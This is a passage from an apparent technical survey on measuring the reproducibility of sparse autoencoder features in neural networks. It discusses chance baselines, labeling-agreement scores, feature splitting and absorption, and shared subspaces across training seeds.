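Width also makes it misleading to report agreement as a multiple of the random level. For a small transformer with 128 dimensions, trained on modular arithmetic, Liu found an average nearest-neighbor cosine of 0.73 between TopK SAEs. This is 2.44 times the random level, so the random level was about 0.30. SAEs for Pythia-410M reached a higher multiple, 4.3 to 4.7, but a lower cosine. The random level for 10,000 features in that model's 1,024 dimensions is only about 0.12, so a multiple of 4.5 is a cosine of about 0.54. The general correction puts both on the same scale, at 0.61 for the small transformer and about 0.48 for Pythia.

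The baseline also has to use the same matching procedure as the score. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports an average decoder cosine of 0.724 between runs and a random baseline of 0.034. The baseline draws candidate partners at random, whereas the real comparison selects them by decoder similarity. Selecting the closest directions from a random dictionary would give a score higher than 0.034, so the gap is partly due to the selection.

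### When training looks finished but agreement is random

These baselines matter because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well before its features become reproducible. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares each stability score with the score of random dictionaries on the same measure. When the SAEs were trained with limited compute on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity between seeds was still within 1.5 percent of the random level. If the random level were 0.16, the measured similarity would be at most about 0.162. Longer training raised the similarity of the directions, but agreement on when features fire and on what they do improved more slowly. The study is also listed as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, with the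 same results.

Liu reports the same gap. On the modular-arithmetic transformer, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while agreement between decoders kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. The two studies are so similar in method and findings that they may not be independent evidence. Still, they give a reason to check for undertraining before concluding that a network has no reproducible features.

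Random directions are a weak baseline for trained dictionaries, because activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions and any dictionary that reconstructs them must have its directions where the activations are. If the activations mostly occupied 100 of 768 dimensions, 16,384 random directions within those 100 would already have nearest neighbors at a cosine of about 0.4, compared with 0.14 for random directions in all 768. Two dictionaries could then score far above the usual baseline without having any particular feature in common. A stricter baseline would use random directions with the same spread as the activations, or SAEs trained on random data with the same average and correlations as the activations.

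Training can also create agreement that no random dictionary would show. Liu tested resampling, which restarts features that have stopped firing. With resampling, average similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the level reached without it. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure rather than to learned structure. This temporary agreement would have looked like a success if the score had been compared with random directions.

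The right control depends on what a researcher wants to rule out. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* (2026) deals with studies that train a new SAE at each stage of fine-tuning, starting from the previous SAE, and treat changes in its features as changes in the network. Retraining alone also changes the features, so the paper's control is to retrain the SAE in the same way on activations from an unchanged network. Feature changes are evidence that fine-tuning changed the network only if they are larger than those in the control.

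### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

Another control replaces the network instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version had the weights from before training. Two others had new random weights with the same average and variance as the trained ones, one with the original word embeddings and one without. For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote labels for 100 features and then used them in the fuzzing test on highlighted tokens.

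In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer networks. As a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred. Scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect features with no pattern, and the features of random networks do have patterns.

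Features from random networks seem to respond to simple patterns. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens in every layer, while features from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. A random network still gives each token a consistent activation, so an SAE can find a feature for "the" even when the network has learned nothing.

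Two labelers would probably agree that a feature fires on "the", whether or not the network had been trained. Their agreement would show that the pattern of firing is clear, but not that training produced it. Heap and colleagues didn't compare labelers or match dictionaries from different seeds, so their study doesn't show how much agreement random networks produce. They also say that SAEs may capture more in trained networks than in random ones. To turn the control into a baseline for agreement, a researcher could have both labelers label features from a random network, or train two SAEs on it with different seeds, and then compute the same score as for the trained network.

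*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained network but randomizes and freezes either the SAE's feature directions or its pattern of activations. These SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). If two SAEs have independent random directions that are frozen, their decoders must agree at exactly the chance level. SAEs can therefore score well on these tests with no agreement beyond chance, so a study of agreement has to measure it directly.

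### Above chance is not the same as high

A score can be far above chance and still low. Under the permutation model, the two labelers with 256 equal groups share about 1,985 joined pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 44. An adjusted Rand index of 0.001 would put them more than ten standard deviations above chance, although they would agree on almost nothing. In a small set, even an extreme score can be weak evidence. C's score of −0.16 against A is the lowest possible for groups of these sizes, but about one in six random labelings with C's group sizes score as low. B's score of 0.42 is better evidence, because only 27 of the 10,395 possible labelings with B's group sizes match it.

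The same distinction applies to dictionaries. The chance that a random direction in 768 dimensions has a neighbor above the usual cutoff of 0.7 is practically zero, and even smaller in larger models. The 30 percent overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B is therefore overwhelming evidence against chance, but a second run would still fail to reproduce most of the features.

Judging whether a score is high requires an estimate of the highest score one could expect. For labelers, this could be how well one labeler agrees with itself when it relabels the same features from fresh snippets. If that agreement is only 0.60, then 0.55 between two different labelers is nearly as good as possible. For dictionaries, the scores of the best available methods provide a rough standard. Song and colleagues reached about 0.80 by tuning for consistency. In one setting on the vision model DINOv2-B,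 Choi and colleagues measured an average decoder cosine of 0.90 for TopK SAEs and 0.67 for Matryoshka SAEs. A score of 0.67 on that network would therefore be poor, even though it would be far above any random baseline.

### Intervals when pairs share a run

An agreement score also needs a confidence interval. Comparing every pair among five training runs gives ten scores, but each run contributes to four of them, so one bad run lowers four scores. Treating the ten scores as independent makes the interval too narrow.

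Suppose the score of runs $i$ and $j$ is an overall average plus an effect of each run and some noise that affects only that pair. If run effects have variance $\sigma_r^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the variance of the average over all pairs of $R$ runs is

$$\frac{4\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{R(R-1)}$$

The first term shrinks only as the number of runs grows. The usual standard error is computed as if pairs were independent. When run effects dominate, it is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{R+1}$, which is 2 for three runs and about 2.4 for five.

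The jackknife is a simple remedy. Leave out one run at a time, along with all its pairs, and average the remaining scores to get $\bar{s}_{(i)}$. If $\bar{s}$ is the mean of these $R$ averages, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{R-1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\left(\bar{s}_{(i)} - \bar{s}\right)^2}$$

The clinical study's score of 0.724 has a standard deviation of 0.003 over three pairs of seeds. If those pairs came from only three runs, the jackknife gives a standard error of 0.0035, twice the usual 0.0017. With so few runs, a 95 percent interval should extend about 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of 2, which gives a range of about 0.71 to 0.74. Researchers with enough computing power can avoid sharing runs between pairs by using each run only once, so that ten runs give five independent scores.

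Many runs also allow a confidence interval for how often a single feature reappears. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared one of them, the anchor, with the other 95. Given the anchor, these comparisons are independent, so the number of runs in which a feature reappears follows a binomial distribution. For a feature that reappears in 75 percent of runs, close to the study's average, the 95 percent interval is about plus or minus 9 percentage points. The overall average still depends on the anchor, so the study repeats the calculation with five anchors and uses the variation among them for its error bars.

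For partitions, the units to resample are features, not pairs of features. The ordinary bootstrap draws features with replacement, so it often draws the same feature twice. The two copies share a label in both labelings, which inflates agreement. Leaving features out, or drawing subsets without repeats, avoids this. The resulting interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of features. If a labeler produces different labels from different snippets, the researcher also has to run it again to measure that variation.

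## Whether a finer labeling disagrees with a coarser one

Labeling B never groups features about different subjects. Each of its groups lies inside one group of A, so B is a refinement of A. Yet the symmetric scores for the two labelings are 0.33 on the Jaccard index, 0.42 on the adjusted Rand index, 0.76 on normalized mutual information, and 0.82 on the Rand index. All the disagreement comes from the 12 pairs of features that A groups together and B separates. For example, features 1 and 3 both fire on mathematics, but B gives them different labels.

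### What the coarser labeler would accept

One view is that these 12 pairs are not disagreements. A label describes what features have in common, and features that share a label can still differ. If one labeler labels features 1 to 4 "mathematics", and another labels two of them "algebra" and the other two "geometry", both can be right about all four. The coarser labeler may have worked from a short list of categories.

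The opposing view is that B contains claims that A doesn't. B implies that features 1 and 3 differ in a way that deserves separate labels, but the coarser labeler might see no difference in the same snippets. A partition doesn't show whether that labeler missed the distinction, thought it unimportant, or would reject it.

A researcher can settle a particular case by asking the coarser labeler about the 12 pairs, or by testing whether "algebra" and "geometry" predict firing on new passages better than "mathematics" does. Without that evidence, a score should at least distinguish labelings that differ only in fineness from labelings that conflict.

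### Two numbers instead of one

Conditional entropy already separates the two cases, because it has a direction: $H(A \mid B)$ is 0 bits, while $H(B \mid A)$ is 1. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, put these quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. With A as the reference, they are

$$\text{homogeneity} = 1 - \frac{H(A \mid B)}{H(A)} \qquad \text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{H(B \mid A)}{H(B)}$$

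Homogeneity is high when each group of B contains features from few groups of A, and completeness is high when B keeps each group of A together. Homogeneity equals the mutual information divided by the reference's entropy alone. For B, homogeneity is 1 and completeness is 0.61. The V-measure is their harmonic mean, 0.76, which equals the mutual information normalized by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies.

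The two Wallace indices, 1 and 0.33 for A and B, do the same job with pairs.

Suppose labeling F is the same as A except that features 4 and 5 are swapped, so the mathematics group contains a law feature and the law group contains a mathematics feature. F has the same number of groups as A but disagrees with it about two features.

| Compared with A | Rand | Homogeneity | Completeness | Wallace 2 | Wallace 1 |
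|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.82 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.33 |
| F | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

B and F have the same Rand index, 54 out of 66, and similar correlation coefficients, 0.52 and 0.54. The one-way scores distinguish them, because one of the two scores is 1 if one labeling refines the other, and both are below 1 otherwise.

The documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.v_measure_score* suggests using the V-measure to compare two independent labelings when nobody knows the truth, because it is symmetric. But the harmonic mean hides which of the two scores was low. The version in Clustering.jl's *V-measure* has a weight, $\beta$, that shifts the emphasis between them:

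$$V_\beta = (1+\beta)\,\frac{h\,c}{\beta h + c}$$

where $h$ is homogeneity and $c$ is completeness. At $\beta = 1$, B scores higher than F, 0.76 to 0.66. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 4.6, F scores higher. The weight therefore decides whether a clean refinement counts as better than a small contradiction, and reporting both scores leaves that decision to the reader.

### One-way scores need a chance level too

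Labeling D gives every feature its own label, so it refines every other labeling and its homogeneity is 1 against any grouping, even a random one.

This can be a problem even when labels aren't unique. Suppose one labeler divides 16,384 features among 256 labels, with 64 features per label, and another puts the features into 8,192 pairs at random. The random pairs have a homogeneity of about 0.88, because identifying a feature's label takes eight bits and knowing its pair leaves at most one bit of uncertainty. The corresponding Wallace index is much harder to inflate. Here it is only about 0.4 percent, the share of random pairs whose two features have the same label in the first labeling.

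The permutation model gives a suitable baseline, which is the average homogeneity against A of shuffled labelings with the same group sizes. This average is 0.54 for B's group sizes and 0.21 for F's. Corrected for chance, homogeneity is 1 for B, 0.57 for F and −0.38 for C. For D it is undefined (zero divided by zero), because shuffled labelings with D's group sizes also score 1.

The same correction applies to the Wallace indices. For A and B, the corrected values are 1 in one direction and 0.27 in the other, and their harmonic mean is the adjusted Rand index, 0.42. A researcher who has calculated an adjusted Rand index can therefore get the two corrected one-way scores with almost no extra computation.

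### A score for each feature

Gates, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *On comparing clusterings*, compare labelings from the standpoint of individual elements, which here are features. Their element-centric similarity takes five steps:

1. Draw a graph with a node for every feature and a node for every group, and link each feature to the groups it belongs to. This is the affiliation graph.
2. Turn it into a graph of features only. A step from one feature picks one of its groups at random and then a random member of that group, which can be the same feature again.
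3. For each feature $i$, start a random walk there. At each point the walk takes such a step with probability $\alpha = 0.9$ and otherwise returns to $i$. Let $p_i(j)$ be the share of time it spends at feature $j$ in the long run.
4. Do this for both labelings and compare the results:

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\sum_j \left|p_i^A(j) - p_i^B(j)\right|$$

5. Average $S_i$ over all features.

For feature 1, the walk in A spends 0.225 of its time at each of features 2, 3 and 4, and 0.325 at feature 1, where it restarts. In B, it spends 0.55 at feature 1 and 0.45 at feature 2. The two differ by 0.225 at each of four features, or 0.9 in total, so $S_1 = 1 - 0.9/1.8 = 0.5$. Every other feature gives the same result, so B scores 0.5 against A. C scores 0.25, and so does D. (The paper's printed formula for partitions adds the restart probability to the other members of the group instead of the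 starting feature. This must be a slip, since the shares would then generally not add up to 1.)

When every feature has exactly one label, $\alpha$ cancels out and no walk is necessary. If feature $i$ is in a group of size $a_i$ in one labeling and $b_i$ in the other, and the two groups have $o_i$ features in common, then

$$S_i = \frac{o_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Each feature's element-centric similarity score is the smaller of two one-way shares, $o_i/a_i$ and $o_i/b_i$. For B the shares are 0.5 and 1, so the score is 0.5. A labeling with the groups {1,2,5,6}, {3,4,9,10} and {7,8,11,12} also scores 0.5 on every feature, although each of its groups mixes two subjects. Element-centric similarity therefore can't distinguish refinement from conflict either, unless the researcher reports the two shares separately. Researchers in text clustering call the averages of these shares B-cubed precision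 and recall.

The method is better at showing where two labelings differ. F scores 0.75 against A on average, but features 4 and 5 score only 0.25, so they are the misplaced ones. B has the same score for every feature because it subdivides every group equally. Gates and colleagues also average each element's score over many labelings. They ran a clustering algorithm 100 times on images of handwritten digits and found that some 3s and 8s changed groups between runs, while the algorithm regularly misgrouped some 1s and 9s. Averaging scores over several labelers could likewise distinguish features that are labeled inconsistently from features that everyone labels the same way.

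Unrelated labelings score above zero. Against A, random labelings average 0.45 with three groups of four and 0.32 with six groups of two. Gates and colleagues consider this appropriate because two labelings with the same number and sizes of groups have something in common. One of their tests compared 32 equal groups with random labelings that had increasing numbers of groups. Element-centric similarity fell as the number of groups grew, which is an advantage over the older measure, normalized mutual information, which rose. But unrelated labelings can still score high when groups are small, because each feature always shares its group with itself. Two unrelated labelings that divide 16,384 features into pairs score 0.50, compared with 0.02 for 256 groups of 64.

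### Several labels on one feature

The stronger reason to use this method is that it doesn't require partitions, so a feature for "the" in mathematical prose can have both a token label and a context label. Suppose a labeler gives each of the 12 features its subject label from A and its token label from C. To turn these labels into a partition, a researcher would have to treat each combination as a new label. No two features have the same combination, so the partition would be D, which loses all the information about groups.

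Element-centric similarity keeps both labels. The labeler with two labels per feature scores 0.45 against A and 0.27 against C. These scores are low because the walk is long enough to move from feature 1 to feature 5 through their shared token label, and from there to the rest of the law group. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, only single steps matter, and the scores against A and C are both 0.625. The value of $\alpha$ doesn't affect scores for partitions but strongly affects scores for overlapping labels, so researchers should report it. The Omega index, which Gates and colleagues also describe, extends the adjusted Rand index to overlapping groups and needs no such setting.

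A method that allows overlap could also compare dictionaries through the texts they process without having to keep only the strongest feature on each token. But when 50 or more features are active per token, a long walk could reach almost any token from any other, so short walks would probably work better. Heavy overlap also requires a lot of computation.

Finally, the method can handle a labeler who supplies both levels, such as "algebra" within "mathematics". Each group gets a level $l$ from 0 at the top of the hierarchy to 1 at the bottom, and links to it get the weight $e^{rl}$. A higher $r$ puts more emphasis on the finer groups. If one labeling contains A's groups at the top and B's at the bottom, its scores are:

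| $r$ | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Gates and colleagues use a value of 8 and say the effect of this choice needs more study. At that value the coarse groups hardly count, so agreeing about the subjects would barely raise a labeler's score.

### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes raise the same question as A and B. In feature splitting, one feature of a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower features of a larger one, as with the base64 features that Bricken and colleagues followed. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting on the task of identifying a word's first letter, where the correct answers are known. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, they found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital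 "L". This split does little harm, since both features are easy to recognize and a researcher can combine them.

The same study describes a less benign kind of split. In another dictionary, one feature appears to fire on words that start with "s", but on "short" a separate feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction is only slightly aligned with the direction for "starts with s" (a cosine of 0.12), but it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature normally would, so it contributes a similar amount of information about the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues turned off the "short" feature, the model's ability to name the first letter dropped sharply, but turning it off had no significant effect if they first removed the part of it that pointed toward "starts with s". They call this feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of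 a general one, which then has exceptions that its label doesn't mention.

Absorption happens because training favors keeping few features active. The word "short" starts with "s", so a faithful dictionary needs two active features for it, while an absorbing dictionary needs only one. Jin and colleagues prove that the usual sparsity rules favor absorption. If the general and specific parts have strengths 3 and 4 at right angles, a penalty on total strength is $3 + 4 = 7$ for two separate features but $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ for a single combined one. Under a TopK rule, the combined feature takes up one place instead of two. To counter absorption, Jin and colleagues add a training penalty on features with similar directions that divide a concept between them across different inputs.

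Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features whose directions were at right angles. One of them, the specific feature, fired only when another, the general feature, did. The SAE learned the general feature's direction perfectly but activated it only when the specific feature was absent. The direction it learned for the specific feature was the sum of the two features' true directions.

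Matching dictionaries by direction can therefore be misleading. The general feature would have a cosine of 1 with its counterpart in a perfect dictionary, although it would miss a fifth of the cases where it should fire. The absorbing feature would have a cosine of 0.71 with each true direction, just above the usual cutoff of 0.7, so it could count as a match for either one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every real SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Two labelers could both write "starts with s" for features from different dictionaries, even if those features had different exceptions.

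### Whether larger dictionaries add features or subdivide them

Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They add a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE adds it to the reconstruction twice.

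Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues compared the features' directions instead. On GPT-2, features whose closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 usually reduced the error, and they class these as novel. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no counterpart above 0.7 in a dictionary of 768. One of these 657 fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller dictionary have cosines of about 0.3 with it. When this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rises from 2.23 to 2.52.

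In the dictionary twice the size, about 43 percent of the features were new by this test, and the rest overlapped with features in the smaller one. The split depends on the cutoff, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.4 for Gemma after inspecting the data.

Some of the overlapping features were close to several features of the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they combined those features rather than subdividing one, like a "blue square" feature that replaces "blue" and "square". To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 directions and rebuilt each original direction from about four of them. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy. Given labels for a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options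 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so these parts miss much of what distinguishes the larger dictionary's features.

A larger dictionary contains subdivided, combined and new features, so it is not simply a refinement of a smaller one. A single similarity score does not distinguish between these three kinds of feature.

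### Features that survive at every size

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that most coarse features remain as dictionaries grow. These features would disappear if larger dictionaries only subdivided and combined them. The researchers trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They call a feature persistent if it has a one-to-one match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6 percent of features were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4 percent for Nemotron. When they matched features by how similarly they fired, 59.7 and 66.4 percent were persistent.

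This is compatible with the result for GPT-2 because the two studies compare dictionaries in opposite directions. Peng and colleagues measure how much of the smaller dictionary survives in the larger one, while Leask and colleagues measure how much of the larger one is new. A larger dictionary that kept every old feature and added as many new ones would score 100 percent on the first measure and 50 percent on the second.

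Peng and colleagues explain splitting with an example about pets. Suppose a model has separate directions for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every text about a dog or a cat also activates "pet". An SAE with room for only one feature learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no single feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, so the general feature returns.

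They found this pattern in features that detect words starting with "a". The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which a feature fires:

| Dictionary size | Feature's main direction | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | a | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | a | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | ab, with some a | 0 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2,048 | ap, with some a | 0 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0 |
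| 2,048 | as, with some a | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 131,072 | a | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 131,072 | ah | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 131,072 | ab | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 131,072 | ap | 0 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 131,072 | as | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |

In the dictionary of 2,048, the general feature does not fire on most words in three of the four groups, but its direction is still close to the general feature's direction in the largest dictionary. Matching by direction would therefore count it as the same feature throughout, which may be one reason persistence is higher by direction than by firing. Peng and colleagues also used the largest dictionary's features to describe the directions of the rest, which assumes that the largest dictionary's features are the basic ones.

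The number of active features may matter more than the size of the dictionary. The smaller SAEs could use only 32 features per text, while the two largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the general "a" feature no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared all used about 35 to 44 features per token, regardless of size, so a tight limit could explain some of the combining there too. A study of how size affects agreement should therefore vary dictionary size and the number of active features separately.

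The larger dictionaries also contained clear hierarchies, such as "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns". Peng and colleagues counted 114,762 pairs of a general and a more specific feature in the largest Gemini dictionary. They also tested how well dictionaries of different sizes recovered known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, the two largest sizes recovered every level best. If this holds elsewhere, a large dictionary is more like a labeling that contains both A and B than like B alone. But the evidence comes from embeddings, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next.

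### What one-to-one matching does to a clean split

The pet example also shows how matching rules treat a split. If dogs and cats are equally common and all three directions are equally strong, the single feature in the small dictionary has a cosine of 0.87 with both "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". Both are well above the usual cutoff, but the common rules give three different results:

| Rule | Share of the two narrower features with a match |
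|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor, starting from the larger dictionary | 2 of 2 |
| One-to-one | 1 of 2 |
| One-to-one, only if neither feature has another candidate | 0 of 2 |

One-to-one matching arbitrarily pairs the general feature with one of the narrower ones and leaves the other unmatched, as if it were new. The strictest rule, which Peng and colleagues use as an additional check, gives no match because the general feature has two candidates. That rule is therefore useful for excluding splits but is a poor measure of how much two dictionaries have in common.

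A difference in size alone also limits the score. A dictionary of 4,096 features can match at most 3.1 percent of a dictionary of 131,072 one to one, even if it is an exact subset. The matched share of the smaller dictionary can still reach 100 percent. As with labelings, a comparison should report the matched share of each dictionary. To identify splits, a researcher can link every pair of features above the cutoff, as Leask and colleagues do, and examine the resulting families instead of limiting each feature to one pair.

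### Meaningful and arbitrary splits

None of these scores shows whether a finer division is worth making. B pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, but pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 would refine A just as well. There are 27 ways to divide A's three groups into pairs, and all of them produce the same contingency table with A. Every index in this literature that is computed from that table therefore gives all 27 the same score, even if only one reflects a real difference between the features.

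Kim and colleagues searched the 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b for arbitrary divisions, which they call incoherent splits. One feature, for example, fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. A label such as "references to 'state'" is accurate for the second feature, and neither feature looks wrong on its own. The problem appears only when someone compares their examples, so scoring labels one feature at a time would miss it.

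Three experts each inspected some of the most similar pairs, and a classifier trained on their judgments labeled the rest. This gave 57, 18 and 42 features with incoherent splits for the three experts, or at most 0.35 percent of the dictionary. These numbers are probably too low. The experts' sessions had found only 23 to 44 percent of the incoherent splits in a set of features that one author later judged with help from a language model. The threefold difference between the experts also suggests that people disagree about which splits make sense. For example, someone interested in spelling might object to the missing "state", while someone interested in politics might be glad that it has its own feature.

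A second fine labeling gives better evidence than the coarse one can. If another labeler, working independently, also divides A's groups into pairs, the researcher can compare the two sets of pairs within each subject. Shuffling labels only within A's groups gives the right chance level, because agreement about the subjects then doesn't raise the score above chance. With four features per subject, two labelers who divide them at random choose the same pairs in a given subject one time in three, but in all three subjects only one time in 27. For dictionaries, the researcher can train a second large SAE from a different seed and check whether it splits the same coarse features in the same way.

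## Whether interpretations that differ can describe the same structure

Researchers draw different conclusions when two dictionaries of the same network share few features. Some conclude that features are mostly products of the method, usually citing the 30 percent overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds. If changing the seed changes most of the features, a feature may reveal more about the SAE than about the network.

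The dictionaries may also describe the same structure in different ways. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this can happen when a concept takes up several dimensions, because many sets of directions represent it equally well. *PhysSAE* interprets low matched cosines in the same way, but cosines near the random level are not enough to support that interpretation on their own.

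The most cautious conclusion is to trust only features that recur, which fits the case that Song and colleagues make for prioritizing consistency.

### Two dictionaries for one space

Suppose that part of a network's activity takes up four dimensions. One dictionary has a feature along each of the four axes. Another has the columns of a 4-by-4 Hadamard matrix (a square array of 1s and −1s whose columns are at right angles) divided by two:

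$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each column has length 1, so the cosine between an axis and a column is an entry of this matrix, either 0.5 or −0.5. Any one-to-one matching of axes to columns has an average absolute cosine of 0.5, and no feature has a match at the usual cutoff of 0.7. Yet both dictionaries span the same space, because half the sum of the four columns is the first axis and other combinations of the columns give the other three axes.

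A researcher can detect this by comparing the spaces instead of the features. If each dictionary has $k$ directions at right angles to one another, $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and $b_1,\dots,b_k$, the overlap of the spaces is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i,j}\cos^2(a_i,b_j)$$

In the example, all 16 squared cosines are 0.25, so the overlap is 1. If the whole space has only four dimensions, this result is guaranteed, because any four independent directions span it. The same overlap is much stronger evidence of shared structure when the full space is much larger. In 768 dimensions, two random four-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of 4/768, or about 0.005.

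Two dictionaries can span the same space without being equally good. If every activation lies along one of the axes, the first dictionary needs one coefficient per activation and the second needs four. SAE training rewards sparsity, so it should favor the first dictionary. The two are interchangeable only if the activations have no preferred directions within the space.

### Concepts that take up several dimensions

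Networks represent some concepts as circles, which have no preferred direction. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in the value of one concept. The activations for days of the week formed a cycle, and those for ages, temperatures and colors also formed smooth shapes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's output also changed gradually, which suggests that the network uses the arrangement.

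Suppose one run represents such a circle with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either run can represent any point on the circle by adding positive amounts of at most two features. If the points are spread evenly, the two runs are equally sparse and accurate. But the closest features in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, which is a cosine of 0.5, so none match. Labelers might correctly describe a feature in one run as "days around Monday" and a feature in the other as "days around Tuesday".

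Runs can also differ in how their features divide up a concept. Bhalla and colleagues describe SAEs that use a small group of features together for every value of a concept, and SAEs in which each feature covers a narrow range of values, which they call tiling. In practice they found a mixture of the two, with many redundant features. Such features may make little sense individually, so a labeler who sees them one at a time could miss the concept or invent one.

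Bhalla and colleagues find the groups by fitting a statistical model of which features tend to fire together and which tend to exclude each other. In artificial data made from known shapes, the groups matched the true shapes even when the individual features did not. The researchers consider the method less reliable for real SAEs, where some features respond to several concepts.

This work shows that equally good dictionaries can have no features in common. It does not show how much of the disagreement between real dictionaries arises this way, which depends on what the unmatched features are like.

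### Features that recur and features that don't

The most detailed evidence comes from the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but few features were close to this average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Between 45 and 52 percent of features were stable, which the researchers define as reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and 8 to 10 percent were unstable, which they define as reappearing in at most 5 percent.

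| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which an average feature fires | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Explanations containing "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Explanations containing "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Effective number of dimensions, out of 768 | about 620 | about 500 |

A typical unstable feature fires on words starting with "Div", while a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The difference was clear enough for GPT-5 to sort 100 explanations into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy without being told what the groups represented.

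The researchers also set features to zero and measured the damage to reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, more than enough to offset the difference in how often the features fire. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage. But stable features can also fire more strongly, and an average over all text gives little weight to a rare concept. A feature for an unusual medical condition could matter a lot in a few documents and still look unimportant on this test.

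The unstable features nevertheless had something in common across runs. A simple classifier that learned to recognize unstable directions in one run did almost as well on another. The researchers then compared the spaces that these directions span. Let $X_s$ hold the unstable directions from run $s$, and let $P_a$ project onto the $r$ main directions of the unstable features from run $a$. The share of run $s$ that run $a$ can account for is

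$$\frac{\lVert P_a X_s\rVert^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This share was close to the one obtained with run $s$'s own main directions. The researchers conclude that seeds often lead SAEs to choose different directions within a shared region.

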